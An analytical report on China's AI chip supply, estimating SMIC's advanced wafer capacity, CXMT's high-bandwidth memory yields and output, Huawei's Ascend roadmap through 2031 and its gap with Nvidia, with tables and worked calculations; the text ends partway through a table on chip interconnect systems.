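Forecasts made in 2025 put SMIC's advanced capacity at around 50,000 wafers a month. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* says CSIS reported a target of that size for 7 nm production by the end of the year. The investment bank Jefferies expected nearly as much (The National, 2025). In early 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gave a far lower starting point, citing people briefed on the plans. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* later gave figures for a wider group of processes.

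| Source | What the figure covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Zafar, on CSIS | SMIC's 7 nm target, end of 2025 | 50,000 |
| The National, on Jefferies | SMIC's advanced capacity, 2025 | Nearly 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia | China's output at 7 nm and 5 nm class | Under 20,000 in early 2026; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
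| Tom's Hardware | Capacity at 22 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025; 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026 |

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing capacity with output. A factory can have machines for 45,000 wafers a month and process far fewer while it installs and adjusts them. But the figures for 22 nm and below also support the lower estimate. If total capacity for those processes was 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, then 45,000 at 7 nm and below would leave almost nothing for SMIC's 14 nm production. Patel and colleagues call their figures conservative, but Nikkei Asia's number looks more plausible for actual output in early 2026.

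The longer-term target is harder to believe. One of Nikkei Asia's sources said China wants to add another 500,000 wafers a month of capacity by 2030, which would be about a thirtyfold increase from the current level in roughly four years. Nikkei Asia doubts that China can expand that much with the equipment it can get.

SMIC's accounts don't show its advanced wafer capacity or yields because they combine advanced chips with a much larger business in older ones. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers that prices would rise. Revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third quarter. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited demand for AI-related chips, but the examples in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution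 accelerates* (Ma, 2026) are power-control, specialty memory and controller chips. AI servers need many of these, and SMIC can make them without its 7 nm lines.

### Huawei's factories and other new lines

SMIC may not remain the only large producer. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) cites an August 2025 *Financial Times* report that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would begin production by the end of that year, and two more in 2026. At full capacity, the three factories could make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Huawei denied having plans for its own factory, and the report's sources didn't know who owned the three.

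Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs the factories. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. This spending is strong evidence that Huawei intends to make chips, but weaker evidence of its future output, because it bought some of the machines for SiCarrier, a toolmaker it set up, to copy. 3DTested doubts that a Huawei factory was good enough in 2025 to make chips for data centres.

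Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, used to make only older chips but could be a quicker source of new capacity. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to, and Nikkei Asia's sources say Huawei is giving technical help. The licence saves Hua Hong years of developing its own process, but its engineers still have to get good yields from their own machines. Nikkei Asia also names two younger companies with links to Huawei. PengXinWei runs pilot lines for Huawei's chip development, and Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, plans to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

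### Eight months from wafer to chip

New capacity takes months to show up in sales. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer for an Ascend 910C, and that packaging and assembly take another two, according to 3DTested. TSMC processes a 7 nm class wafer in 90 to 100 days, and advanced packaging adds 30 to 60. Including packaging, the total is about eight months for SMIC's chips and four or five for TSMC's. Tom's Hardware compares eight months with three, apparently leaving out TSMC's packaging time.

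Multipatterning lengthens the cycle but can't explain all the difference, since TSMC's first 7 nm process also used only DUV. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better lithography machines, or slower equipment and less automation in general. If wafers are waiting for scarce machines, the long cycle is a sign that the factory is close to full capacity.

On an eight-month cycle, the chips that Huawei receives in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. Machines that SMIC installs in late 2026 will not add chips until mid-2027. The delay also slows yield improvements, because engineers often have to wait for finished wafers to learn whether a change has worked.

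### Who gets the wafers

In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) count at least 15 chip designers that want SMIC's 7 nm class capacity. Nikkei Asia's sources say central and local governments help allocate the wafers, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the server maker Sugon.

Huawei's phone processors compete with its AI chips for SMIC's advanced capacity. At the illustrative yields above, a wafer makes 321 phone processors or the logic for 25 Ascend 950s, so each Ascend uses as much capacity as about 13 phones. If Huawei needed 30 million phone processors in a year, making them would take about 8,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues think SMIC gave Ascend a small share of its capacity in 2025 because small phone dies made better business sense. They also argue that China could easily increase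 that share, since other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still have their processors made at TSMC.

Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. JP Morgan expects it to get 300,000 to 350,000 large dies. Making those dies at a 20 percent yield would take nearly 2,000 wafers a month.

The same method gives a rough total for Huawei. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, 430,000 of them 910Cs. If SMIC made all the dies for them, it would need about 11,000 wafers a month. Adding wafers for the phones and Cambricon brings the total to about 21,000. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity is well above that, so they treat memory as the tighter limit. Under Nikkei Asia's estimate, SMIC would already be at full capacity. Leftover TSMC dies would reduce the need somewhat, and a 40 percent yield on the 910C's dies,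 with the same defect density for the 950, would halve the number of wafers needed for Ascends. If Nikkei Asia's lower estimate is right, Huawei would soon run short of logic dies once the memory shortage was solved.

JP Morgan's model for 2025 is lower still, with Chinese factories making 600,000 to 650,000 dies of about 700 square millimetres for Huawei. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers a month at a 30 percent yield would give about 2 million dies of the 910C's size, and Patel and colleagues' forecast for the year works out at about 2.5 million.

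### The stock of imported machines

Further expansion depends on machines, most of which China still imports. SMIC bought lithography machines in bulk before the Dutch controls of 2023, according to a copy of CSIS's report posted on SemiWiki. That left it short of American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. The shortage of inspection and measurement machines also held back SMIC's yields, because engineers use them to find the defects they need to fix. According to Zafar's summary, SMIC later overcame a key part of the equipment shortage by acquiring American deposition and other tools.

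Gaps between the American and allied rules helped Chinese companies build up these stocks. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to order years' worth of equipment. They also say that ASML is still allowed to sell its NXT:1980 machines, which can print 7 nm class chips, to China and even to certain SMIC sites. 3DTested says that Chinese buyers in general can get a version of this machine, but SMIC cannot. Either way, a machine that another Chinese company buys legally could add to national capacity, especially now that Hua Hong has access to SMIC's processes.

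Chinese toolmakers can replace some imports. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia that they have made meaningful progress except in lithography, where Chinese-built machines are the least mature. Until those machines improve, imported DUV machines limit how many exposures China can make each month, and finer processes need more exposures per wafer. If SMIC's N+4 process fits 20 percent more transistors on each wafer but needs 20 percent more machine time per wafer, SMIC will get better chips from the same machines but no more transistors in total.

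## Models of China's high-bandwidth memory supply

Even if SMIC makes enough logic dies, Huawei can't turn them into finished Ascend chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). As the stockpile of foreign HBM shrinks, Huawei's output increasingly depends on how much Chinese companies can make. CXMT, the largest of them, had 10 percent of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the fourth-largest share, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Almost none of CXMT's sales are HBM.

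### Why AI chips need the bandwidth

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters fill 80 GB and the model uses all of them for every token, the Ascend 950DT, which reads 4 TB a second, can generate at most 50 tokens a second for one user. The 950PR, which reads 1.6 TB a second, can generate at most 20. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help, because both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

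A chip waits less if it uses each parameter for many tokens while it has it loaded. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and each token needs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. The number of tokens that a chip must process together to keep its arithmetic units busy is therefore

tokens = operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

Both versions of the Ascend 950 perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. To use that full speed, the 950DT has to process 125 tokens at once and the 950PR about 310. Prompts often run to thousands of tokens, which the chip can process together, so even the 950PR's slower memory is fast enough for reading them. When the chip is writing answers, an operator can reach these numbers only by serving hundreds of users at the same time. The benefit of doing so is limited because the chip also has to read separate working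 data for each user's conversation.

### How factories make HBM

HBM gets its bandwidth from a very wide connection. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, has 1,024 data lines, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 TB a second. An ordinary memory module has far fewer data lines because its lines have to cross a circuit board.

ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides high-bandwidth memory into three parts: the DRAM dies, the base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that holds them together. The DRAM factory etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These columns, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry signals from one die to the next. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and cuts it into dies. It stacks 8 or 12 of these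 on a base die and joins them with thousands of tiny solder bumps.

CXMT has chosen the same method of joining memory dies as SK Hynix, the market leader, according to Digitimes' *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. In this method, the manufacturer melts all the solder in a stack at once, then fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens. The heat can warp the thin dies, and one bad joint can ruin the stack.

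Losses multiply with height. If each layer has the same chance of succeeding, the yield of the stack is that chance raised to the power of the number of layers:

| Success rate per layer | Yield of 8-die stacks | Yield of 12-die stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% |
| 84% | 25% | 12% |

The lower two rows are close to the HBM3E yields that two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters in October 2026, which were about 70 percent at SK Hynix and 20 to 30 percent at CXMT. They didn't say whether these were yields of dies or finished stacks. If they meant 8-die stacks, CXMT adds each layer successfully about 84 percent of the time and SK Hynix about 96 percent. At that rate, CXMT would find 12-die stacks much harder to make economically.

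CXMT sells billions of dollars' worth of modern DRAM but still discards most of the HBM3E it makes. This suggests that assembling a stack is harder than making advanced DRAM, the opposite of what Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* argued earlier.

### From wafers to AI chips

Models of HBM supply follow the memory through the factory:

AI chips = wafers × working dies per wafer ÷ dies per stack × stack yield ÷ stacks per chip × package yield

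Here is an illustrative calculation for one wafer, with 8-die stacks and four stacks per AI chip. It uses 600 dies, which is about how many fit on a wafer if each is slightly larger than 100 square millimetres.

| Step | Assumption | Result for one wafer |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM dies | | 600 |
| Working dies | 70% work | 420 |
| Assembled stacks | 8 dies each | 52 |
| Working stacks | 30% work | 16 |
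| Assembled AI chips | 4 stacks each | 4 |
| Working AI chips | 80% work | 3 |

Of the 600 dies, only about 100 end up in a chip that Huawei can sell.

The September 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues, that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, assumes that CXMT makes about 2 million stacks. At eight stacks per chip, that gives

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

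The upper end of the range would take 2.4 million stacks. Neither figure allows for packaging failures. If a fifth of packages failed, 2 million stacks would be enough for only 200,000 working chips.

Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. On that view, the memory shortage would reduce Huawei's potential output by about 95 percent. But they were probably too optimistic about the supply of logic dies. At the illustrative SMIC yields used earlier, 5 million 910Cs would take about 74,000 wafers a month, more than the 60,000 they expected SMIC to have in total at 7 nm and below.

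CXMT's filings for its stock market listing later gave analysts better data. They show that about 99 percent of its revenue in 2025 came from DDR and LPDDR, the ordinary memory in computers and phones. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, concluded that only a tiny part of its capacity could have gone to HBM, and forecast a steep rise:

| End of year | CXMT's total capacity (wspm) | Capacity for HBM (wspm) | Share for HBM |
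|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Epoch AI builds its model on this path, with two adjustments for timing. Because CXMT reaches these levels only at the end of each year, its average during the year is lower. An Ascend chip also takes five months to finish after CXMT starts the memory wafer, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. Together, the adjustments cut the estimate for 2026 from 360,000 wafers (30,000 a month) to about 90,000.

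Huawei doesn't get all of this memory. Epoch AI assumes that it receives 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for more. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory company in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sends all of it to Huawei. For 2026, this gives Huawei the HBM from about

90,000 × 0.75 + 9,000 = 76,500 wafers

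Epoch AI bases its figure of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs on these wafers, which works out to 3.1 per wafer. The yields in the illustrative table are one combination that gives this number, though Epoch AI may divide the losses differently.

The figure of 240,000 chips happens to be close to the one in the 2025 forecast, but these chips need less memory. Each 950DT has four memory stacks, compared with eight for a 910C, so Huawei needs just under a million working stacks for all 240,000.

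The total also depends on which version of the 950DT Huawei builds. Huawei lists one with 144 GB of memory and one with 96 GB, both with the same bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that all the 2026 chips are the 96 GB version, with four 8-die stacks instead of four 12-die stacks. It rules out that this version is a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack, because such a chip would have 108 GB and three-quarters of the bandwidth. If Huawei built only the 144 GB version, the same dies would be enough for at most 160,000 chips, and fewer in practice because taller stacks fail more often.

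### CXMT, XMC and YMTC at the end of 2026

Successive generations of HBM include HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E, which so far has been made only as samples. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and by 2026 it and Samsung were both making HBM4, according to The Investor.

CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. In October 2025, Digitimes wrote that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and that some reports put its yield only narrowly behind Samsung's. By June 2026, Korean industry sources said that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and that the company had only enough supplies for a sample run. They thought mass production was unlikely that year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

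In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun to make HBM3E, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, which means making a product before customers have finished approving it. T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors and could put it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests went well.

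Reuters' sources said in late October that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months despite its poor yields, because Chinese chip designers badly needed the memory. The sources expected CXMT's memory to cost more than comparable foreign HBM. One said that in testing it performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E.

That could matter for the 950DT, which needs 1 TB a second from each of its four stacks to reach 4 TB a second. The HBM3E standard allows that speed, but the original HBM3 standard allows only about 0.8 TB a second per stack, which would give the chip about 3.3 TB a second.

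The other Chinese companies are further from large-scale HBM production, or play a different part in it:

| Company | Main business | HBM in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | DRAM | HBM3E samples with customers; limited production planned by the end of the year |
| XMC | Flash memory and contract manufacturing | At the start of its ramp |
| YMTC | Flash memory | Expected to work on assembly with partners |
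| JHICC | DRAM | HBM2E in small amounts, mainly for verification and niche uses |

YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, has useful experience from bonding wafers directly together in its flash products. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* predicts that YMTC will concentrate on assembling HBM with local partners instead of competing with CXMT in DRAM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that JHICC's yields have improved but its scale remains limited.

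Estimates of how far CXMT is behind depend on what they compare. CXMT reached small-scale HBM3E production about two years after SK Hynix began mass production. The Investor, citing The Information, reports that people familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leading HBM makers. The longer estimate is probably more useful for forecasting, since SK Hynix was already selling HBM3E in volume two years ago, while CXMT has only reached small-scale production.

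These reports make Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 domestically supplied 950DTs in 2026 look too high. That many chips would need about a million working HBM stacks, and with a five-month lag, CXMT and XMC would have had to start all the wafers for them by the end of July. In June, CXMT reportedly had supplies for a sample run, and in late November Downing found that no Chinese company had HBM in volume. Huawei could have an undisclosed Chinese source for the memory it sells under its own name, but no evidence of one has come out. More likely, Huawei will make fewer 950DTs in 2026 or rely more on smuggled memory for them, and Chinese HBM will reach the modelled level during 2027.

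### Access to the machines

HBM production depends less on the best lithography than logic does, and China can still buy many of the machines for it. Epoch AI lists the export controls that apply to each step in building a stack, and Patel and colleagues describe the restrictions on bonding machines:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Restricted for China |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines, but not Tokyo Electron's |
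| Lining the holes and filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Accretech | To a limited extent |
| Cutting out the dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |
| Holding thinned wafers on carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Joining the stack | Hanmi | Hanmi's bonders for HBM3 |

Patel and colleagues don't think the limits on bonders matter much, because a factory can run older ones more slowly without adding much to its costs. They consider the equipment for making the vertical holes critical, and wrote that CXMT could still get leading machines from Japanese suppliers. CXMT had also bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, but it was still not listed in September 2025. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own capacity to make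 the holes and do the stacking, so they could still do this work if only CXMT were restricted.

Chinese toolmakers, including Naura and Maxwell, are developing machines for assembling HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. A factory that has to use unproven Chinese machines relies less on foreign suppliers but may make less memory for several years. TrendForce attributes the delay in CXMT's HBM3 to both technical barriers and localization mandates.

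### The slower memory in the Ascend 950PR

Huawei can avoid the HBM shortage by not using HBM, as it appears to have done in the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks that if the 950PR's memory isn't ordinary LPDDR, CXMT could have designed a custom memory for Huawei that follows no industry standard. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth.

The saving in wafers is large. Suppose each LPDDR die holds 2 GB and each wafer gives 800 working dies. The 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026 would then need

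750,000 × 128 GB ÷ 2 GB ÷ 800 = 60,000 wafers

before any packaging failures. That is 5,000 a month, less than 2 percent of CXMT's capacity. By this rough calculation, one wafer of ordinary memory supports about 12 of the 950PR, while one wafer of HBM supports three of the 950DT. The 950PR gets more memory per wafer mainly because its dies are smaller and don't go through the stacking that ruins so much HBM.

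An operator can use 950PRs to process prompts, a stage called prefill, and then pass their working data to 950DTs, which generate the answers. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same specifications as the 950PR, with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB a second from another type of non-HBM memory. Epoch AI says it wouldn't be surprising if American AI companies were using the Nvidia chip for prefill too, so the 950PR's design isn't just a sign of desperation.

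But a data centre containing only 950PRs would be unbalanced. Services that read long documents and give short answers could use many of them. Models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering need more of the faster chips, as does reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model improves by making many attempts and getting feedback on them. Patel and colleagues' objection to LPDDR, which rested on reinforcement learning and large-scale use, still applies to a chip that has to handle every workload.

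Huawei's specifications for chips up to 2029 show no plan to repeat the workaround, though the company could change them if HBM stays scarce. Researchers may also find ways to run models with less memory traffic, but these would help Nvidia too.

### Capacity in 2030

Forecasts for 2030 depend on two uncertain numbers, China's total DRAM capacity and the share that goes to HBM. Epoch AI extrapolates the HBM share from 9 percent in 2026 and 20 percent in 2028 to about 32 percent in 2030. The table applies a rounded 30 percent to several estimates of total capacity. Its last column compares the results with the HBM capacity forecast for the end of 2026, which is 30,000 wafers a month for CXMT and 33,000 for China as a whole, including XMC.

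| Estimate for 2030 | DRAM capacity (wspm) | HBM capacity (wspm) | Growth from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, forecast by Patel and colleagues in 2025 | 490,000 | 147,000 | 5× |
| CXMT, if it triples its capacity | 1,050,000 | 315,000 | 10× |
| China, other analysts' estimate in Epoch AI | 1,400,000 | 420,000 | 13× |
| China, Epoch AI's optimistic scenario | 2,000,000 | 600,000 | 18× |

The lowest estimate is already out of date, because Wang and colleagues now expect CXMT to reach 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. The highest estimate would require almost six times CXMT's 2026 capacity. Tripling that capacity is more plausible but would still be hard. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add capacity for 70,000 to 85,000 wafers a month each year from 2026 to 2028, and at that pace it would reach around 650,000 by the end of 2030.

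Wafer capacity also doesn't measure how much usable HBM each wafer produces. Foreign factories get more from each wafer, and they are expanding too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese factories. It expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, because Chinese companies will have more wafers and better yields.

### What could speed up or slow down the ramp

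Yield could change the forecast fastest. If CXMT raised its HBM3E yield from 25 percent to SK Hynix's 70 percent, it would get 2.8 times as much memory from the same wafers. CXMT has already sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve yield. The models already include some improvement, so their estimates would rise only if yield improved faster than projected.

A delay would have a large effect because the planned growth is steep. If capacity rises steadily along the path in Wang and colleagues' forecast, about 385,000 of CXMT's HBM wafers would go into chips finished in 2027. A six-month delay to the whole path would cut that number by almost 40 percent, to about 235,000. The late start of mass production makes a delay of this length quite plausible.

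CXMT also has to decide how much of its capacity to use for HBM. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that CXMT would switch 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM. That is twice what Wang and colleagues expect by the end of the year. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relays a similar Korean report, which also says CXMT will move to 12-die stacks in 2027. Wang and colleagues' lower figure fits the filings and the production delays better, and the higher one is best read as a plan.

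CXMT has a financial reason to expand HBM production slowly. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary DRAM so expensive that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Wang and colleagues say this memory now earns higher margins than HBM. Most of CXMT's HBM stacks also go to waste, so it probably loses a lot of profit on each wafer it moves to HBM. The government wants more AI chips and can press CXMT to accept that loss. Wang and colleagues' forecast of 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028 already includes such pressure, so these figures are not what CXMT would choose for commercial reasons alone.

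New factories would ease this conflict, but slowly. Leong (2026), in *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage*, reports that in August 2026 CXMT was in early talks about funding for another large DRAM factory in Beijing. That factory is unlikely to add many wafers before the last years of the decade. Wang and colleagues expect the Shanghai site to start adding capacity sooner, in 2027, and think it could eventually process more than 400,000 wafers a month.

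Huawei may also get a smaller share of CXMT's HBM than the models assume. T-Head and Cambricon, which compete with Huawei, were reportedly among the first companies to test CXMT's HBM3E. If Huawei's share in 2027 were 50 percent instead of 70, it would get over a quarter less HBM from CXMT than expected, though China's total supply would not change.

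## Huawei's published chip roadmap to 2031

The wafer and memory models estimate how many AI chips China can make. To convert that number into computing power, forecasters also need to know how fast each chip will be. For future Ascend chips, the main source is Huawei's own roadmap, published in September 2025 at its annual conference, Huawei Connect. Huawei added later chips in a keynote at an engineering conference in 2026, then revised the dates at Huawei Connect that September.

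Huawei has committed to releasing a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with about twice the arithmetic speed of the last. It gives no production volumes, and analysts have to infer which SMIC process each chip will use. In 2025 Huawei said it would meet demand using the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", so the plan doesn't depend on getting EUV machines. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that at the 2026 conference the company brought forward the launch of its next chips but admitted that supply can't keep up with demand.

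### Dates and specifications after the September 2026 revision

Huawei originally planned a single Ascend 960 for late 2027 (Caixin Global, 2025), but has now split the chip into DT and PR versions, as it did with the 950. The table combines the 2025 specifications in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* with the revised ones in 李 (2026), *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*. The 990 entry comes from Epoch AI's account of the engineering keynote. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, and a dash means coverage of the announcements gives no figure.

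| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Latest date | 8-bit PFLOPS | 4-bit PFLOPS | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | — | 8 | — |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | — | 2029 | 8, if speed doubles | 16, if speed doubles | — |
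| Ascend 990 | — | 2030 | — | — | — |

Huawei has a good record so far of meeting its chip dates. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* covers its official launch. Huawei was quoting prices for the 950DT by September, though that doesn't prove customers have received the chip.

杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, reports that Huawei expects the 960DT chip to be "ready" in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. Customers gain less time than that because the large systems built from the chip go on sale later. 李 gives the second quarter for the air-cooled version and the third for the liquid-cooled one, while 董, in *华为全联接大会*, gives the third and fourth. Huawei had planned to sell its 960 system in the fourth quarter of 2027, so the liquid-cooled version would arrive one quarter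 early on 李's dates and no earlier on 董's.

The larger surprise was the 960PR. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, points out that its 4-bit speed is double what observers expected. That equals the speed Huawei had planned for the 970 a year later. Designers can add circuits that speed up only 4-bit arithmetic, so the chip's 8-bit speed may not have doubled too. This uncertainty affects forecasts in H100-equivalents, which use 8-bit speed. Huawei's promise to double speed again in 2028 is also ambiguous, because the 970 could have either 8 or 16 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic.

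### The gap with Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's current generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. The first systems using its successor, Rubin, are due in the second half of 2026. Rubin Ultra and Feynman come after that. The table compares 4-bit speeds. Epoch AI gives the B300's speed and a median estimate for Rubin Ultra, and its ratios imply about 35 PFLOPS for Rubin.

| Year | Huawei | PFLOPS | Nvidia | PFLOPS | Nvidia's lead in speed | Nvidia's lead in bandwidth |
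|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 950DT | 2 | B300 | 13.5 | 7× | 2× |
| 2027 | 960DT | 4 | Rubin | 35 | 9× | 2.3× |
| 2028 | 970 | 8 | Rubin Ultra | 38 | 5× | 2.2× |

Epoch AI wrote before the September revision that the gap in speed would widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. The higher figure matches Rubin against the Ascend 950, since 35 ÷ 2 = 17.5. When Epoch AI made the comparison, the 950 was due to be Huawei's best chip for most of 2027. If the 960DT arrives in the first quarter, the gap of 17.5 times will last only from Rubin's launch until then, and drop to about 9. (A Rubin Ultra twice as fast as Rubin would also be 17.5 times as fast as a 960DT, but Nvidia has reportedly delayed its densest Rubin Ultra systems to 2028.)

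The smaller gap in 2028 is less certain. Epoch AI thinks Rubin Ultra could be from one to two times as fast as Rubin, which would make it 4 to 9 times as fast as the 970. Nvidia also plans to ship Feynman that year. Huawei had scheduled the 970 for the end of 2028, so for most of the year buyers would compare Rubin Ultra with the 960. By 2030, when the 990 is due, Nvidia could be starting to sell Feynman's successor.

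Epoch AI matched each Huawei chip with the Nvidia chip of similar speed and estimated that Huawei is three to four years behind. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend close to the B200, which Nvidia launched in late 2024, so Huawei would reach that level four years later. The 960DT has almost exactly the 8-bit speed of the H100 from 2022, a lag of more than four years. But the 960PR should reach the 970's planned 4-bit speed by the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after the B200, so Epoch AI's range now looks slightly too long for processing prompts at low precision.

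Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. The 960DT would have 9.6 TB a second, more than Blackwell's 8 TB, little more than two years after Blackwell came out. But this is weak evidence of a self-sufficient supply chain, because Huawei has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will mostly use Korean memory.

The 950DT also compares less well on price than it did. At the prices Epoch AI assumed, it gave the same bandwidth per dollar as a B300. At the roughly $37,000 Huawei was quoting in September 2026, it gives only a little more than half as much.

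### Larger packages

A designer can make a chip faster with denser transistors, larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei can expect little from density. Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the 950 and 960 on the same N+3 process and that the 970 will probably move to N+4, which fits about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Huawei nonetheless plans for the 970 to be four times as fast as the 950. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the 970 needs

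4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much logic silicon

The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so the 970 would need about seven of that size. Better circuit design could reduce the number, but Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's plans up to 2028 depend mainly on packaging. The 960DT needs no new process, which may be one reason Huawei could bring it forward.

Larger packages fail more often. Suppose a packaging plant attaches each die or memory stack successfully 97 percent of the time. A 950DT has two logic dies and four memory stacks, so 83 percent of packages would work. With seven logic dies and eight memory stacks, only 63 percent would work, and each failure would waste far more good silicon.

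Larger packages also use up wafers faster. If one SMIC wafer yields enough working dies for 25 Ascend 950s, it yields enough for about 12 chips with twice as much logic. Each of those is twice as fast, so the total computing power per wafer hardly changes. The 960DT also uses more memory relative to its speed. It has up to 288 GB for 2 PFLOPS of 8-bit speed, or 144 GB per PFLOPS, compared with 96 GB per PFLOPS for the smaller version of the 950DT. While memory limits production, switching from that version to a full-sized 960DT would reduce the total computing power Huawei can ship by a third, though its customers would get more memory capacity and bandwidth.

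Nvidia already uses large packages. Blackwell combines two logic dies, each close to the largest size that can be printed, about 850 square millimetres. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times that limit in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. Nvidia can fill them with chips whose transistors are packed about twice as densely as SMIC's.

### Thousands of chips in one system

Huawei can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Chips in a large AI cluster exchange data constantly and often sit idle until it arrives. Manufacturers therefore connect groups of chips with a much faster network than the rest of the data centre uses. Nvidia connects 72 chips this way in one rack. Huawei, which calls its systems SuperPoDs, started with 384 chips across 16 racks.

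| System | Chips connected | One-way link per chip (TB/s) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
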